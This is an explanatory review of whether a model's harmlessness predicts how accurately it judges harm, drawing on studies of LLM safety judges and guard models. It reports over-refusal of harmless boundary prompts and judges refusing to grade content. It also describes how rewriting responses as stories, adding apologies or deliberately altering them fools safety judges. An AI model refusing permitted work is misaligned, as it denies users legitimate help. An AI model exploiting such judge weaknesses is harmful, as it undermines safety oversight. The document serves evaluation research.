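# Does a Model's Own Harmlessness Predict How Accurately It Judges Harm?

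## What would it mean for harmlessness to predict judgement of harm?

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes produce harmful content, and developers need to know how often. Testing yields far more text than people can read, so developers hand most of the reading to another model. This model, called a judge, receives a request, a response or both, and returns a verdict, usually "safe" or "unsafe". Some judges are general-purpose models working from written instructions. Others are guard models, which are usually small and have been fine-tuned (trained further on a narrow set of examples) only to classify text as safe or unsafe. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) calls model judges the primary way to evaluate safety at scale, and notes that researchers rarely check more than how well they agree with people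 on simple benchmarks.

Suppose a team wants a model to grade 50,000 answers from its customer-service chatbot, and one of the candidates has the best safety record, having almost never produced harmful content in published tests. That record doesn't show how accurately the model would grade the answers. Choosing it for its record assumes, plausibly, that a model that reliably avoids harm can also recognize it.

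The safety record measures harmlessness, meaning how rarely a model produces harmful content when it answers requests. The team needs accurate harm judgement, meaning correct verdicts when someone asks the model whether a text is harmful. In extreme cases, a model can have one without the other. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) points out that an assistant which answers every question with "I don't know" would be harmless but completely useless. It would also be useless as a judge of harm. Conversely, a model that obeys every instruction could label harmful text accurately and also write it when asked.

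### Requests and responses

Judging harm can mean judging whether a request is for something dangerous or whether a response provides it. The two judgements can differ, because a model may refuse a dangerous request or give a harmful response to one that looks innocent.

*Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese-language benchmark for safety judges, contains a case of the latter kind. A model faithfully translated a message that glamorised smoking and dismissed its health effects. The benchmark's rules count the translation as unsafe because it preserves the message, but the judge rated it safe. A judge that focuses mainly on the request will tend to make this mistake because translation seems like a mechanical task.

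Judging the response alone also causes errors. *Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both text and images, compared automated verdicts with human ones on a sample of 2,939 response pairs. In image editing, a judge that saw only the output could not reliably identify violations because it lacked the instruction explaining the edit's purpose. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) uses one prompt for judging the request and another for judging the response. With the first, judges classify the request as safe, dual-use (open to good and bad purposes) or unsafe. With the second, they assess separately whether the model refused and whether the response is safe, among other things.

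The distinction matters because a refusal is a reaction to a request. A model with an excellent record of refusing has shown, at most, that it can recognize harmful requests, but the team with the 50,000 answers needs a judge that can tell which responses are harmful.

### Reasons to expect a link, and to doubt it

To refuse only harmful requests, a model must somehow distinguish them from harmless ones. Much of the knowledge this requires, such as which drugs are dangerous together, would be just as useful for judging harm. Training also connects harmlessness to judgement, because developers teach models norms about harm, and a model that has absorbed these norms should apply them to other models' text as well as its own.

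Both arguments have a weakness. The argument from knowledge works only if a model refuses selectively, and safety records often don't show that it does. *SSP-Bench* (2026) found that models which refuse more harmful prompts also refuse more harmless prompts that lie near the boundary. The Spearman correlation between the two was 0.836, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Models in the Qwen 3.5 family scored 98–99% on safety but complied with only 78–84% of the harmless prompts. If someone used those refusals to classify 100 requests, 10 of them harmful, the models would catch nearly all 10 but also flag 14 to 20 harmless ones, so most of the flags would be wrong. Everyday requests are easier than boundary cases, so the share of wrong flags would probably be lower in practice, but a high safety score alone doesn't show whether a model judges harm well or just refuses readily.

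The argument from shared norms holds only if the model's norms match the ones the team wants applied. Alloula and colleagues tested 13 judges, including general models and safety specialists, and found them generally unlikely to change their evaluations when a new context or safety definition differed from their existing assumptions. So a model that is harmless by its developer's standard can still judge harm inaccurately by the team's standard.

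A more basic doubt is that a model may use different internal mechanisms to refuse, which is an action, and to judge, which is a classification. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, looked for this division in open-weight models. In OLMo-3 and Llama 3.1, the internal signal for refusing was nearly unrelated to the signal for approving or disapproving of conduct; in Qwen 2.5 the separation was less certain. Removing the refusal signal from OLMo-3 cut its refusal rate from 0.25 to zero but barely changed its moral judgement (0.73 against 0.75). This evidence is indirect, because judging the morality of a scenario is not the same as grading a response for harm. And in Llama 3.1, unlike in OLMo-3, refusal appeared to draw on broad moral content.

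Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, go further and argue that models often refuse without understanding why a request is harmful. They switched off the internal components that mattered most for reasoning. A simple classifier reading the models' internal states could then barely tell true answers from false ones, but it still separated safe from unsafe almost perfectly. Hu and colleagues take this as a sign that refusal relies on surface patterns. The result could also mean that plain cases of harm are easy to recognise and need little reasoning. If so, nearly every model should judge plain cases well, and any advantage of safer models would have to appear in borderline cases.

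Surface patterns can mislead a judge of responses. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) showed 11 judges pairs of responses that were identical except that one began with an apology, so the correct verdict was a tie. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the apologetic version by a net 97 percentage points, Command R preferred the version without the apology by 49 points, and Command R Plus showed almost no preference. A model that has learned to refuse with an apology might well treat apologies as a sign of safety, but Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant did not check whether the more harmless judges had the stronger bias.

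### What people say when they choose a judge

Hardly anyone states in print that a safe model will make a good safety judge. Researchers who explain their choice usually give other reasons:

- Agreement with people. Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CompanionSafe*, a study of AI companions, chose Claude Sonnet 5 because its verdicts came closest to human ones.
- A high rank on a test of judging. *ANCHOR* (2026), which audits models that carry out tasks on a computer, chose Gemini 2.5 Flash for its top place on the benchmark RewardBench 2 and its capacity for long inputs.
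- The type of error. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) passed over the guard model Llama-Guard-3 for a cross-check because earlier work had found that it missed successful attacks.
- General capability. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant observe that many researchers default to the largest and most capable model, usually a version of GPT-4, and rarely examine that choice.

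The safety record is absent from these reasons. It may still sway teams that never explain themselves.

*Constitutional AI* comes closest to stating this idea explicitly. It describes an early Anthropic method for training a harmless assistant without human labels of harm. The assistant drafts two responses to a harmful prompt, and a second model, the feedback model, picks the less harmful one according to a short written principle. Those choices are used to train a preference model, which then scores the assistant's responses during further training. Bai and colleagues wrote that such supervision could keep pace with stronger systems if the supervisor also becomes more capable and "the supervisor remains aligned with our intended goals and constraints".

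Their own supervisor, however, had no harmlessness training. It was usually a pretrained model, which had only learned to predict text. When they wanted step-by-step reasoning, they used an assistant trained only for helpfulness, and crowdworkers found such assistants more harmful than those trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Training on the supervisor's choices still produced an assistant that crowdworkers rated more harmless than those trained on human labels of harm. So a feedback model can be useful without being harmless. Bai and colleagues did not test a harmless feedback model, so their results don't show whether one would have done better.

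Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, state the opposite of the assumption. They tested 37 general models on up to 534 items, with reference labels from a single annotator, and concluded that models "aligned for benign behavior" are unsuitable for judging harmful content because they sometimes refuse to judge it. Llama 3.3 70B was the clearest example. They also had to drop three OpenAI models because content filters blocked too much of the material. Their results support a weaker conclusion, since most models managed the task and GPT-4o, which they list among the models that occasionally refused, was the best judge.

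### How to score a judge

Scoring a judge requires reference labels, which are verdicts, usually from people, that count as correct. For example, suppose 10 of 100 responses are harmful, and the judge flags 12, including 8 of the harmful ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge says "unsafe" | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Judge says "safe" | 2 | 86 | 88 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The judge is right on 94 of the 100 items, so its accuracy is 94%. Its precision, the share of flagged items that are harmful, is 67% (8 of 12). Its recall, the share of harmful items that it flags, is 80% (8 of 10). Its false positive rate, the share of harmless items that it flags, is about 4% (4 of 90). Many papers combine precision and recall into the F1 score, their harmonic mean, which is 0.73 here.

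Accuracy flatters judges when harm is rare. A judge that always says "safe" gets 90% on this set and catches nothing. Cohen's kappa corrects for that by removing the agreement that chance alone would give. The judge says "safe" 88% of the time and the reference labels do so 90% of the time. Two raters handing out verdicts at random in those proportions would agree on 0.88 × 0.90 + 0.12 × 0.10 = 0.804 of the items. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most that was possible:

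(0.94 − 0.804) / (1 − 0.804) ≈ 0.69

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The judge that labels everything "safe" scores 0, as does one that labels everything "unsafe".

Precision also depends on how common harm is in the test set. With 50 harmful and 50 harmless responses, the same judge, making errors at the same rates, would flag 40 harmful responses and about 2 harmless ones, so its precision would rise from 67% to 95%. Researchers often balance their test sets this way, so a precision figure from a paper may greatly overstate the judge's precision on a chatbot that rarely produces harmful responses.

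Judge refusals, where the judge or a filter around it declines to process an item, leave gaps in the table. Suppose the judge above declined 3 of the 8 harmful responses it would otherwise have caught. Its recall would fall to 5 of 10, or 50%, if the refusals count as misses, but only to 5 of 7, or 71%, if they are excluded. Unless a paper states which rule it used, its recall figure can conceal many missed harmful responses.

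### Two ways to test the link

One test is to measure many models' harmlessness and their accuracy as judges of harm, then check whether the two rankings match. This test is the closest to the team's problem, since the team is choosing among existing models. The rankings could match just because more capable models do better at both. A model's safety record would then still predict how accurately it judges harm, but the team would do better to look at capability directly.

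Both measurements are also less reliable than they look. Harmlessness is usually measured by the attack success rate, the share of adversarial requests that drew a response a judge considered harmful. *CompanionSafe* reports average rates from 3.8% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 43.2% for Qwen3-32B, all based on the verdicts of Claude Sonnet 5. Another judge might rank the models differently. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) had two judges from different developers grade the same models. The judges' results had a correlation of 0.990 on needless refusals but only 0.356 on harmful compliance.

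A model's accuracy as a judge varies with the grading task. GPT-4o reached an F1 score of 0.96 in Biskupski and Kleber's English-language tests. On Arabic responses, *Redteaming Leading Arabic LLMs with ASAS* (2026) found that GPT-4o was about 50% accurate and caught about 22% of the unsafe responses. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest agreement with people in *CompanionSafe*, at a kappa of 0.95, but came last of four judges in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), where it matched human labels on 82% of 200 responses. The winning judge's verdicts had helped to select those responses. Models therefore have to be compared on the same grading task, and the result may not carry over to another task.

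The other test makes a single model more or less harmless and checks whether its judgement changes too. Size and general ability stay roughly constant, so a change in judgement is easier to trace to the change in behaviour. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models. The fine-tuning used ordinary, harmless data, yet it raised compliance with harmful requests by at least 10 percentage points in 84 versions, and one version complied with 91.7% of them. Cao and colleagues fitted a simple classifier to each original model's internal states and applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. Using the internal states at the end of the request, the classifier still ranked harmful requests above harmless ones almost without error in every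 version.

So the models had become much less harmless but still held the information needed to judge whether requests were harmful. Whether they would have used it is less clear. Just before the answer begins, the same classifier, with its threshold unchanged, missed a median of 39% of harmful requests in the versions that had become more compliant. Cao and colleagues also read the models' internal states rather than asking for verdicts, and they studied only requests. A direct test would have each model grade the same human-labelled responses before and after the change.

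## How closely do model judges agree with people about harm?

Good model judges now agree with people about as well as people agree with each other on the mix of responses that a safety test usually produces. But several well-known guard models did little better than guessing on responses that another judge had already flagged. Much of the gap probably comes from which responses people labelled, and the rest from the kind of harm, the language, the wording and the judge.

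These studies compare judges with people or with one another, and rarely measure how harmless the judges are. They give only indirect evidence about the link between harmlessness and judgement, by showing where judges make mistakes and a safer model could do better.

### Studies that checked their own judge

Researchers who use a model to grade thousands of responses often check it by asking people to label a small sample. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) studied whether rewording or translating a harmful request changes how models respond. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the responses, and one person labelled 185 of them without seeing its verdicts. Their agreement on whether a response gave useful harmful content, measured by kappa, was 0.92 for English, 0.82 for Chinese and 0.81 for a mix of the two languages.

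Three other studies also measured how well people agreed with one another. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) looked at social harms, such as chatbots that encourage emotional dependence. *Chain of Risk* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) graded models' answers and written reasoning against 20 safety principles. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) examined how language and references to time affect models' safety.

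| Study | Sample that people labelled | Kappa between judge and people | Kappa among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 185 responses | 0.86 | only one annotator |
| Huang and colleagues | 90 items | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Li and colleagues | 80 samples | 0.71 (reasoning), 0.74 (answers) | no higher |
| *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* | 270 responses | about 0.69 | 0.69 |

The judge's 0.69 in the last row is calculated from the paper's counts. The judge matched the experts on 234 of 270 responses, passing 26 harmful responses and flagging 10 harmless ones. Given the reported precision of 94.4%, about 195 of the 270 responses were harmful, so the judge missed about 13% of the harmful ones. The paper reports 9.6% because it divides the 26 misses by all 270 responses.

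Agreement varies more in other validations. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) reports kappas of 0.81 to 0.84 for safe-or-unsafe verdicts in Hindi, Bengali and Marathi. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) had three models grade responses to users who showed signs of psychosis. Agreement with the human consensus differed substantially between judges, with kappas of 0.75 for Gemini, 0.68 for Qwen and 0.56 for Kimi.

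The samples are small. If 90 items split evenly between harmful and harmless, a kappa of 0.71 has a margin of error of roughly 0.15, and an uneven split widens it. Huang and colleagues' results therefore can't show whether their judge was really worse than a person. Li and colleagues got 1,600 scores from their 80 samples by applying all 20 principles to each, but the 20 scores for one text are not independent. Selection probably affects the published results too, since a team whose judge fails its check is likely to change the judge or its instructions before publishing.

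Agreement figures also depend on how many of the responses are harmful. When Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o re-grade 250 responses, it agreed with Claude on 95.2% of them, but nearly all of those were responses both judged harmless. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.67. One judge flagged 21 responses and the other 19, but they flagged only 14 in common and split on 12.

*MHSafeEval* (2026) tests models in the role of a mental-health counsellor. Its judge matched expert verdicts on 78% to 87% of items and caught more than 90% of the responses that experts called harmful, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39. This pattern arises when most of the sample is harmful and the judge flags too many of the harmless items.

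Model judges agree with people most often when a response clearly refuses or complies. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), one person sorted 105 responses by what the model had done. The automated labels matched that person's for 35 of the 38 responses marked as compliance and 18 of the 21 marked as refusals, but only 5 of the 27 marked as "safe help". These labels describe behaviour rather than harm, but partly helpful responses are also hard to judge for harm. A judge will therefore look more accurate on a sample full of outright refusals than on one full of partial answers.

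### Near-chance accuracy on flagged responses

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (March 2026) reports by far the worst results for judges. The researchers gave 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety test, to four open-weight models: Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3 32B. They used five attack settings, from plain requests to automated attacks. People rated 6,642 responses from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 and above counted as harmful. The researchers rated 2,370 of these and hired annotators for the other 4,272. When they reviewed 90 of the annotators' assignments, they agreed with 95% of the harmful-or-harmless labels.

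Four judges graded the responses: Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, Llama Guard 3 and HarmBench's classifier. All four are fine-tuned classifiers, so the study doesn't test general models such as GPT or Claude. The main test used a subset of 2,746 responses, half of them harmful so that guessing would give 50% accuracy. The HarmBench classifier was right on 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses to plain requests and 58% of Gemma 3 27B's. The paper gives the judges' average accuracy as 57% in one place and 53% in another.

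A judge can also score badly because its threshold for calling something harmful is too high or too low. To rule this out, the researchers calculated how often each judge scored a randomly chosen harmful response above a randomly chosen harmless one. Chance is 0.5 on this measure, and JailJudge got between 0.48 and 0.64 on Llama 3.1 8B's responses, depending on the attack, so no threshold would have made it accurate on them.

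The study's main limitation is that people labelled only responses that a fifth judge, a fine-tuned model called StrongREJECT, had already flagged. The researchers did this because most attacks fail, and paying people to label thousands of obvious refusals would have used up the budget. But it means the results describe accuracy on a selected, difficult set.

People rated 1,437 of the flagged responses harmful and 5,205 harmless, so StrongREJECT was right about only 22% of them. (The paper reverses the percentages, but it also says that fewer responses received higher harm ratings, which fits the counts.) StrongREJECT could still judge ordinary responses well, because one of the attacks makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. Over 10,000 attempts, a judge that wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000 would produce about 10 false flags, even if the model never produced a harmful response.

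The selection also affects the four judges' scores. StrongREJECT flagged every response in the set as harmful, including the harmless ones. A judge that always agreed with StrongREJECT would therefore score exactly 50% on the balanced subset, however accurate it was on ordinary responses, and judges that make similar errors would score close to that. The set also leaves out every harmful response that StrongREJECT missed, so it can't show what share of all harmful responses the four judges would catch.

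A judge can have high accuracy overall and low accuracy on difficult responses. Suppose a safety test yields 1,000 responses, 900 clear and 100 difficult. A judge that is right on 98% of the clear ones and 55% of the difficult ones is right on about 94% overall.

Two of the same judges did much better on a less selective sample. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested them on 100 responses from an existing dataset, half of them judged harmful by a majority of three people. HarmBench's classifier scored 83% and Llama Guard 3 92%. Here too, some of the requests came from HarmBench, so the subject matter can't explain the whole difference.

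Accuracy on difficult responses still matters because safety tests report the responses that a judge flags. If four in five flags are wrong, the reported attack success rate will be far too high (a later section covers how to correct for this). Leaving out the hardest requests helps only partly, since the judges averaged 70% accuracy on the 41 requests they handled best.

### The effect of wording

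Eiras and colleagues also tested whether style alone can change a verdict. They had a language model rewrite the 100 responses as bullet points, news and a story while keeping the content. New human harm labels matched the original labels on 99–100% of the rewrites.

Rewriting the responses as stories lowered recall for three of the four judges. HarmBench's classifier fell from 88% to 64%, ShieldGemma from 50% to 30% and WildGuard from 98% to 88%. Llama Guard 3 caught as much harm as before but flagged more harmless responses (18%, up from 12%). Bullet points made almost no difference. The set had only 50 harmful responses, so the 24-point drop for HarmBench's classifier is 12 responses. Deliberate manipulation did far more damage. When Eiras and colleagues altered responses to mislead the judges, WildGuard, the most accurate of the four in the original test, missed every harmful response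 in two of three attacks.

General models prompted to act as judges have the same weakness. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant gave 11 such models 2,303 pairs of responses and asked which response in each pair was safer, or whether the two were equally safe. The pairs covered misinformation, self-harm, toxicity, sexual content and child sexual abuse. Two experts labelled the pairs about child sexual abuse, which made up half of the set. Three trained annotators labelled each of the other pairs.

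The judges agreed with the human verdict on 62–71% of pairs. This is lower than in most of the 2026 validations, partly because comparing two responses is a different task from giving a verdict on one. Judges were also told to call a tie if two responses were equally safe, while annotators were encouraged to pick the better-written one, so some of the disagreement may have nothing to do with harm. But on child sexual abuse, the two experts agreed on 97% of pairs and the best judge matched them on only 78%, so human inconsistency doesn't explain the judges' results there.

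The paper's headline figure, an apology effect of up to 98%, comes from the artificial test described earlier, which used near-identical responses. In a more realistic test, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant took pairs of responses from different models, added an apology to all of one model's responses and measured the change in that model's win rate. The largest change was 15 percentage points, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, and the win rate changed by more than 2 points for nine of the 11 judges. The order of the two responses had an even larger effect, shifting Claude 3 Haiku's results by 29 points. Effects of this size could easily reverse the safety ranking of two models.

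Larger judges did not consistently agree with people more often than smaller ones. They did in three of the five model families: Llama 3 (71% against 66%), Claude 3 (70% against 66%) and Mistral (68% against 65%). The two Command R models tied at 62%, and GPT-4o mini scored slightly higher than GPT-4o (69% against 68%). Size had no consistent effect on bias either. Smaller models were less affected by the order of the responses in the Llama, Mistral and Command R families, but more affected in the Claude and GPT-4o families.

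High agreement with people did not guarantee resistance to wording. Llama 3 70B had the highest agreement, yet in the near-identical pairs it favoured the apologetic response by a net 66 points. The apology had almost no effect on Command R Plus, which had the joint-lowest agreement. A judge can thus match human labels for the wrong reason. If most safe responses in a test set contain an apology, a judge that relies only on apologies will score well there but fail elsewhere.

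These judges and the classifiers in *Know Thy Judge* and *A Coin Flip for Safety* date from 2023 and 2024. Current general models are much more capable, which may explain some of the better results in 2026. Grading the labelled responses from *A Coin Flip for Safety* with a current model would help separate the effect of the judge from that of the sample.

### The kind of harm and the language

Judges handle violence better than bad advice. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, from May 2026, compared six judges on GPT-4o mini's responses to two sets of requests. One set had 300 requests that involved regulated advice or automated decisions, such as estimating a credit score or choosing whom to hire. The other had 56 requests about violence, crime and similar harms. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa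 but works for any number of raters.

Agreement between the judges on whether the English responses were safe, measured by alpha, was 0.60 for violence but no better than chance for regulated advice (−0.04). Unlike the other judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of the advice unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not give it. Judges could also contradict themselves. Gemini 2.5 Flash once rated a response safe in English but rated its Hindi translation unsafe for lacking warnings, which the English version also lacked.

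The study has no human labels, so it can't show whether Haiku or the other judges were right. But six judges that disagree this much can't all agree closely with people. The comparison also makes the judges look better on violence than they otherwise would, because GPT-4o mini mostly refused those requests and refusals are easy to grade.

*IndicSafe* (2026) compared GPT-4o's judgments with people's and found a milder version of the same pattern. Agreement (kappa) was 0.71 for harmful instructions and 0.70 for health misinformation, but 0.61 for political manipulation and 0.56 for ambiguous prompts. People checked 5% of the data.

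GPT-4o did far worse in Arabic. People rated roughly half of the responses in *Redteaming Leading Arabic LLMs with ASAS* unsafe, so the accuracy of about 50% and recall of about 22% mentioned earlier imply that GPT-4o also flagged about 22% of the safe responses. If so, the responses it flagged were no more likely to be harmful than the ones it didn't. The paper gives few details about how GPT-4o was run as a judge, and the calculation would change if accuracy meant matching the exact grade on the paper's four-grade safety scale.

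Language alone is unlikely to explain the poor result. In *IndicSafe*, GPT-4o reached kappas of 0.65 to 0.69 in Hindi, Bengali and Marathi, and Zhou and colleagues' judge did well in Chinese. The Arabic test differed in two other ways. Human experts tried to draw the worst response they could from each model and recorded the prompts that worked best, so the responses were probably harder to judge than usual. A quarter of the prompts also concerned Islamic and Arab culture, where the annotators' idea of harm may differ from the one GPT-4o learned in training.

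### When people disagree

All these scores treat human labels as correct, but people often disagree about harm, and how much they disagree depends on the material. For *CourtGuard* (2026), three annotators labelled the safety of responses to nine sets of prompts, most of them attacks. Their agreement, measured by a version of kappa for several raters, averaged 0.79 and ranged from 1.0 for ordinary prompts to 0.48 for one of the attacks. For *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual test, ten people checked each sampled item against a written safety rule. Individual verdicts matched the dataset's labels 81.6% of the time overall, but only 72.6% on responses that the researchers had written to be borderline.

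A judge can agree with people more often than people agree with each other, although researchers often treat agreement among people as a ceiling. Suppose two annotators apply the same standard and each independently misjudges 10% of responses. They will agree on 82% of responses (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), while a perfect judge would agree with each of them on 90%. This may be how the judges in *Chain of Risk* could match or beat the agreement among people. A majority vote of three such annotators cuts the error rate in the labels from 10% to about 3%, so a perfect judge would agree with about 97% of those labels.

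Some human disagreement does look like error. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) gave annotators and three leading models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1) detailed definitions of harm and asked them to judge users' intent in 392 HarmBench conversations. On non-violent crime, three people failed to agree unanimously in 30.1% of conversations, compared with 8.4% for the three models. On harassment, the rates were almost equal (4.3% and 3.8%). In the 91 cases where most people and most models gave opposite verdicts, the researchers found two systematic kinds of human mistake.

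Models don't always agree this well. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), pairs of models gave conflicting labels to 10–20% of the items in BeaverTails, a widely used safety dataset. Models can also agree with each other and still be wrong. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found several requests on which its four judges were nearly unanimous but consistently contradicted the human labels.

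*Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?* (Atil, Gupta et al., 2025) compared agreement among models with agreement between models and people. The researchers collected responses from three small models to 984 prompts. Seventeen pairs of students ranked the three responses to each prompt by harmfulness, and so did GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the large models' rankings resembled one another (0.70–0.79) more than they resembled the students' (0.53–0.60). The students also called more responses harmful than the large models did. The smallest gap was between the students and Sonnet on one small model's responses, of which the students rated 61% harmful and Sonnet 56%.

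People did not agree perfectly here either. Two of the researchers also ranked the responses to 85 of the prompts, and the similarity between their rankings and the students' was 0.66. On those prompts, Sonnet's rankings were about as similar to the students' (0.67) but less similar to the researchers' (0.57). Whether Sonnet agrees with people as well as they agree with each other therefore depends on whose rankings it is compared with.

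Collecting more labels and taking a majority vote can remove careless mistakes, but not disagreement over what should count as harmful. If one group considers any request about alcohol unsafe and another does not, neither is making an error, and a judge can't agree with both. Its accuracy then depends on whether it applies the same standard the labelers used.

Alloula and colleagues measured how well judges apply a changed safety policy. They wrote two variants of a policy. One classified all mentions of self-harm as safe and all mentions of sexual content as unsafe, and the other classified even neutral information on sensitive topics as unsafe. On prompts in four languages, the new rules should have changed more than 15% of the verdicts, but the judges changed only about 5%. Removing the original policy barely affected their accuracy, which suggests that they had been relying on a standard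 learned in training.

The judges could follow the new rules better than these results suggest. When Alloula and colleagues kept the same rules but replaced the labels "safe" and "unsafe" with "1" and "2", the judges changed their verdicts more than twice as often. So when a judge disagrees with people, it may have understood the text but applied a different standard of harm.

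## Do better-behaved models rank higher as judges?

Models that write better answers usually judge answers better too, and two studies of hate speech hint at something similar for harm. But the evidence for harm is weaker. The strongest correlations come from a study of general quality that hardly covered harm. The hate speech studies are more relevant, but in one, the effects of safety training can't be separated from other differences between models, and the other tested only five models in both roles.

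All this evidence compares different models. The next section covers experiments that make a single model more or less harmless.

### Ranking models as writers and as judges

Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025), in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, ranked 15 models by how well they write answers and again by how well they judge them. GPT-4o set the standard for both rankings. The procedure had three steps:

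1. Each model answered the instructions in a benchmark. AlpacaEval has 805 instructions, many of them open-ended, and Arena-Hard has 500 that are harder and more technical.
2. GPT-4o compared each answer with an older GPT-4 model's answer to the same instruction, once in each order. The share of comparisons that a model won decided its rank as a writer.
3. The 15 models then compared the same pairs of answers themselves. Their agreement with GPT-4o's choices, measured by kappa, decided their rank as judges.

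Liu and colleagues call the match between the two rankings generation-evaluation consistency. The Spearman correlation was 0.97 on Arena-Hard, 0.84 on AlpacaEval and 0.94 on WildBench, which has a more even mix of creative writing, reasoning and requests for information.

Before the third step, Liu and colleagues discarded every pair for which GPT-4o's choice changed when the answers swapped places, which removed 58.3% of the comparisons on AlpacaEval and 50.7% on Arena-Hard. Without this filter, the correlations fell to 0.74 and 0.79. The filter makes sense for their purpose, since GPT-4o was probably guessing on many of those pairs, and disagreeing with a guess isn't a mistake. But a safety team needs a verdict on every response, so the lower figures are the better guide.

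Harm is also only a small part of what the study measures. A footnote defines "alignment" as following instructions and giving helpful, high-quality responses, which goes beyond harmlessness. The judging instructions put precise execution of the task first and list harmlessness only among the secondary criteria, after helpfulness, accuracy and level of detail. A model could therefore rank near the top in both roles without being especially harmless or good at recognising harm.

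### When one model sets both standards

Using GPT-4o as the standard for both rankings can make them match simply because some models share its biases. Suppose GPT-4o rates longer answers higher. A model with the same bias would write long answers and pick the longer answer when judging, so it would rank high in both roles even if people preferred short answers.

AlignEval, a benchmark that Liu and colleagues built from their results, shows that a model's rank as a judge can depend on whose preferences count as correct. AlignEval scores models only as judges, on 2,671 pairs of answers, and uses the score to estimate how well they write. One version treats GPT-4o's choices as correct, and the other uses those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Among 23 models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first by Claude's choices but tenth by GPT-4o's. An earlier version of GPT-4o ranked second by GPT-4o's choices but tied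 for seventh by Claude's.

The same thing could happen with harm. If one model decides both which responses are harmful and which verdicts are correct, models that share its idea of harm will look both safer and better at judging harm.

Shared taste can't explain the whole link, because much of it remains when human preferences are the standard for both writing and judging. Liu and colleagues took the 23 models' ranks as writers from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes between pairs of answers. They ranked the models as judges on HelpSteer3, a dataset of human comparisons, keeping only pairs where the annotators clearly preferred one answer. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.81. This is the best evidence that writing well and judging well go together, although it concerns general quality rather than harmlessness.

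Even this link may not help a team choose between strong models. In the published scores, the correlation between writing and judging is about 0.75 among the 12 models that ranked lowest on Chatbot Arena, but only about 0.17 among the top 11. Correlations shrink when the models are more alike, and 11 models are too few for a precise figure. But most of the 0.81 correlation seems to come from the difference between strong and weak models, and few teams would consider the weak ones.

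### Censored and uncensored models on hate speech

In *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit*, Selvaganapathy and Nasim (2026) compared "censored" models, which had substantial safety training, with "uncensored" models, which had little. Both groups classified explicit and implicit hate speech while playing political personas, which showed how easily a persona could change their verdicts.

Censored models had a strict accuracy of 69.0%, compared with 64.1% for uncensored ones. Some people expect the opposite and favour uncensored models for this kind of work, because safety training might bias a model's verdicts. Neither group's accuracy was high, and models in both struggled with irony.

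Personas also had less effect on the censored models. This resistance is useful if the persona is a distraction, but it may be a problem for a team that wants its judge to apply an unfamiliar policy. Similarly, Alloula and colleagues found that judges kept applying their own standard of harm after the policy had changed.

The size of the advantage is doubtful. In the preprint, Selvaganapathy and Nasim (2025) gave 78.7% for the censored group and the same 64.1% for the uncensored one. The gap shrank from 14.6 percentage points in the preprint to 4.9 in the later version. Since only the censored figure changed, the most likely explanation is that they changed which censored models they counted or how they scored those models' answers.

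The way refusals are counted could alone produce a change this large. If the censored models declined to classify one post in eight and were right on 78.7% of the rest, their accuracy would be 78.7% with refusals excluded and about 69% with refusals counted as errors. There is no evidence that this happened, but refusals can be common enough to matter. In *AfriGuard* (2026), a study of safety in African languages, up to 70% of judgements on unsafe prompts in those languages failed or were blocked (a later section covers judge refusals). Whatever the cause, the revision changed the censored figure by 9.7 points, about twice the gap that remains.

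Selvaganapathy and Nasim also became more careful about what explains the gap. In the preprint, they attributed the censored models' resistance to personas to safety alignment. In the 2026 version, they say that "censorship-as-deployed" describes the difference between the groups better than safety alignment in isolation. A deployed model reflects all of its developer's choices, including its size, general training and any filters around it. Uncensored models could do worse because they are smaller or older, or because removing their safety training damaged other abilities.

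This comparison also doesn't test harmlessness directly. The two groups differ in how much safety training they had, which is only a rough guide to how often each model produces harmful content. And group averages can't show whether the more harmless models within each group were the better judges.

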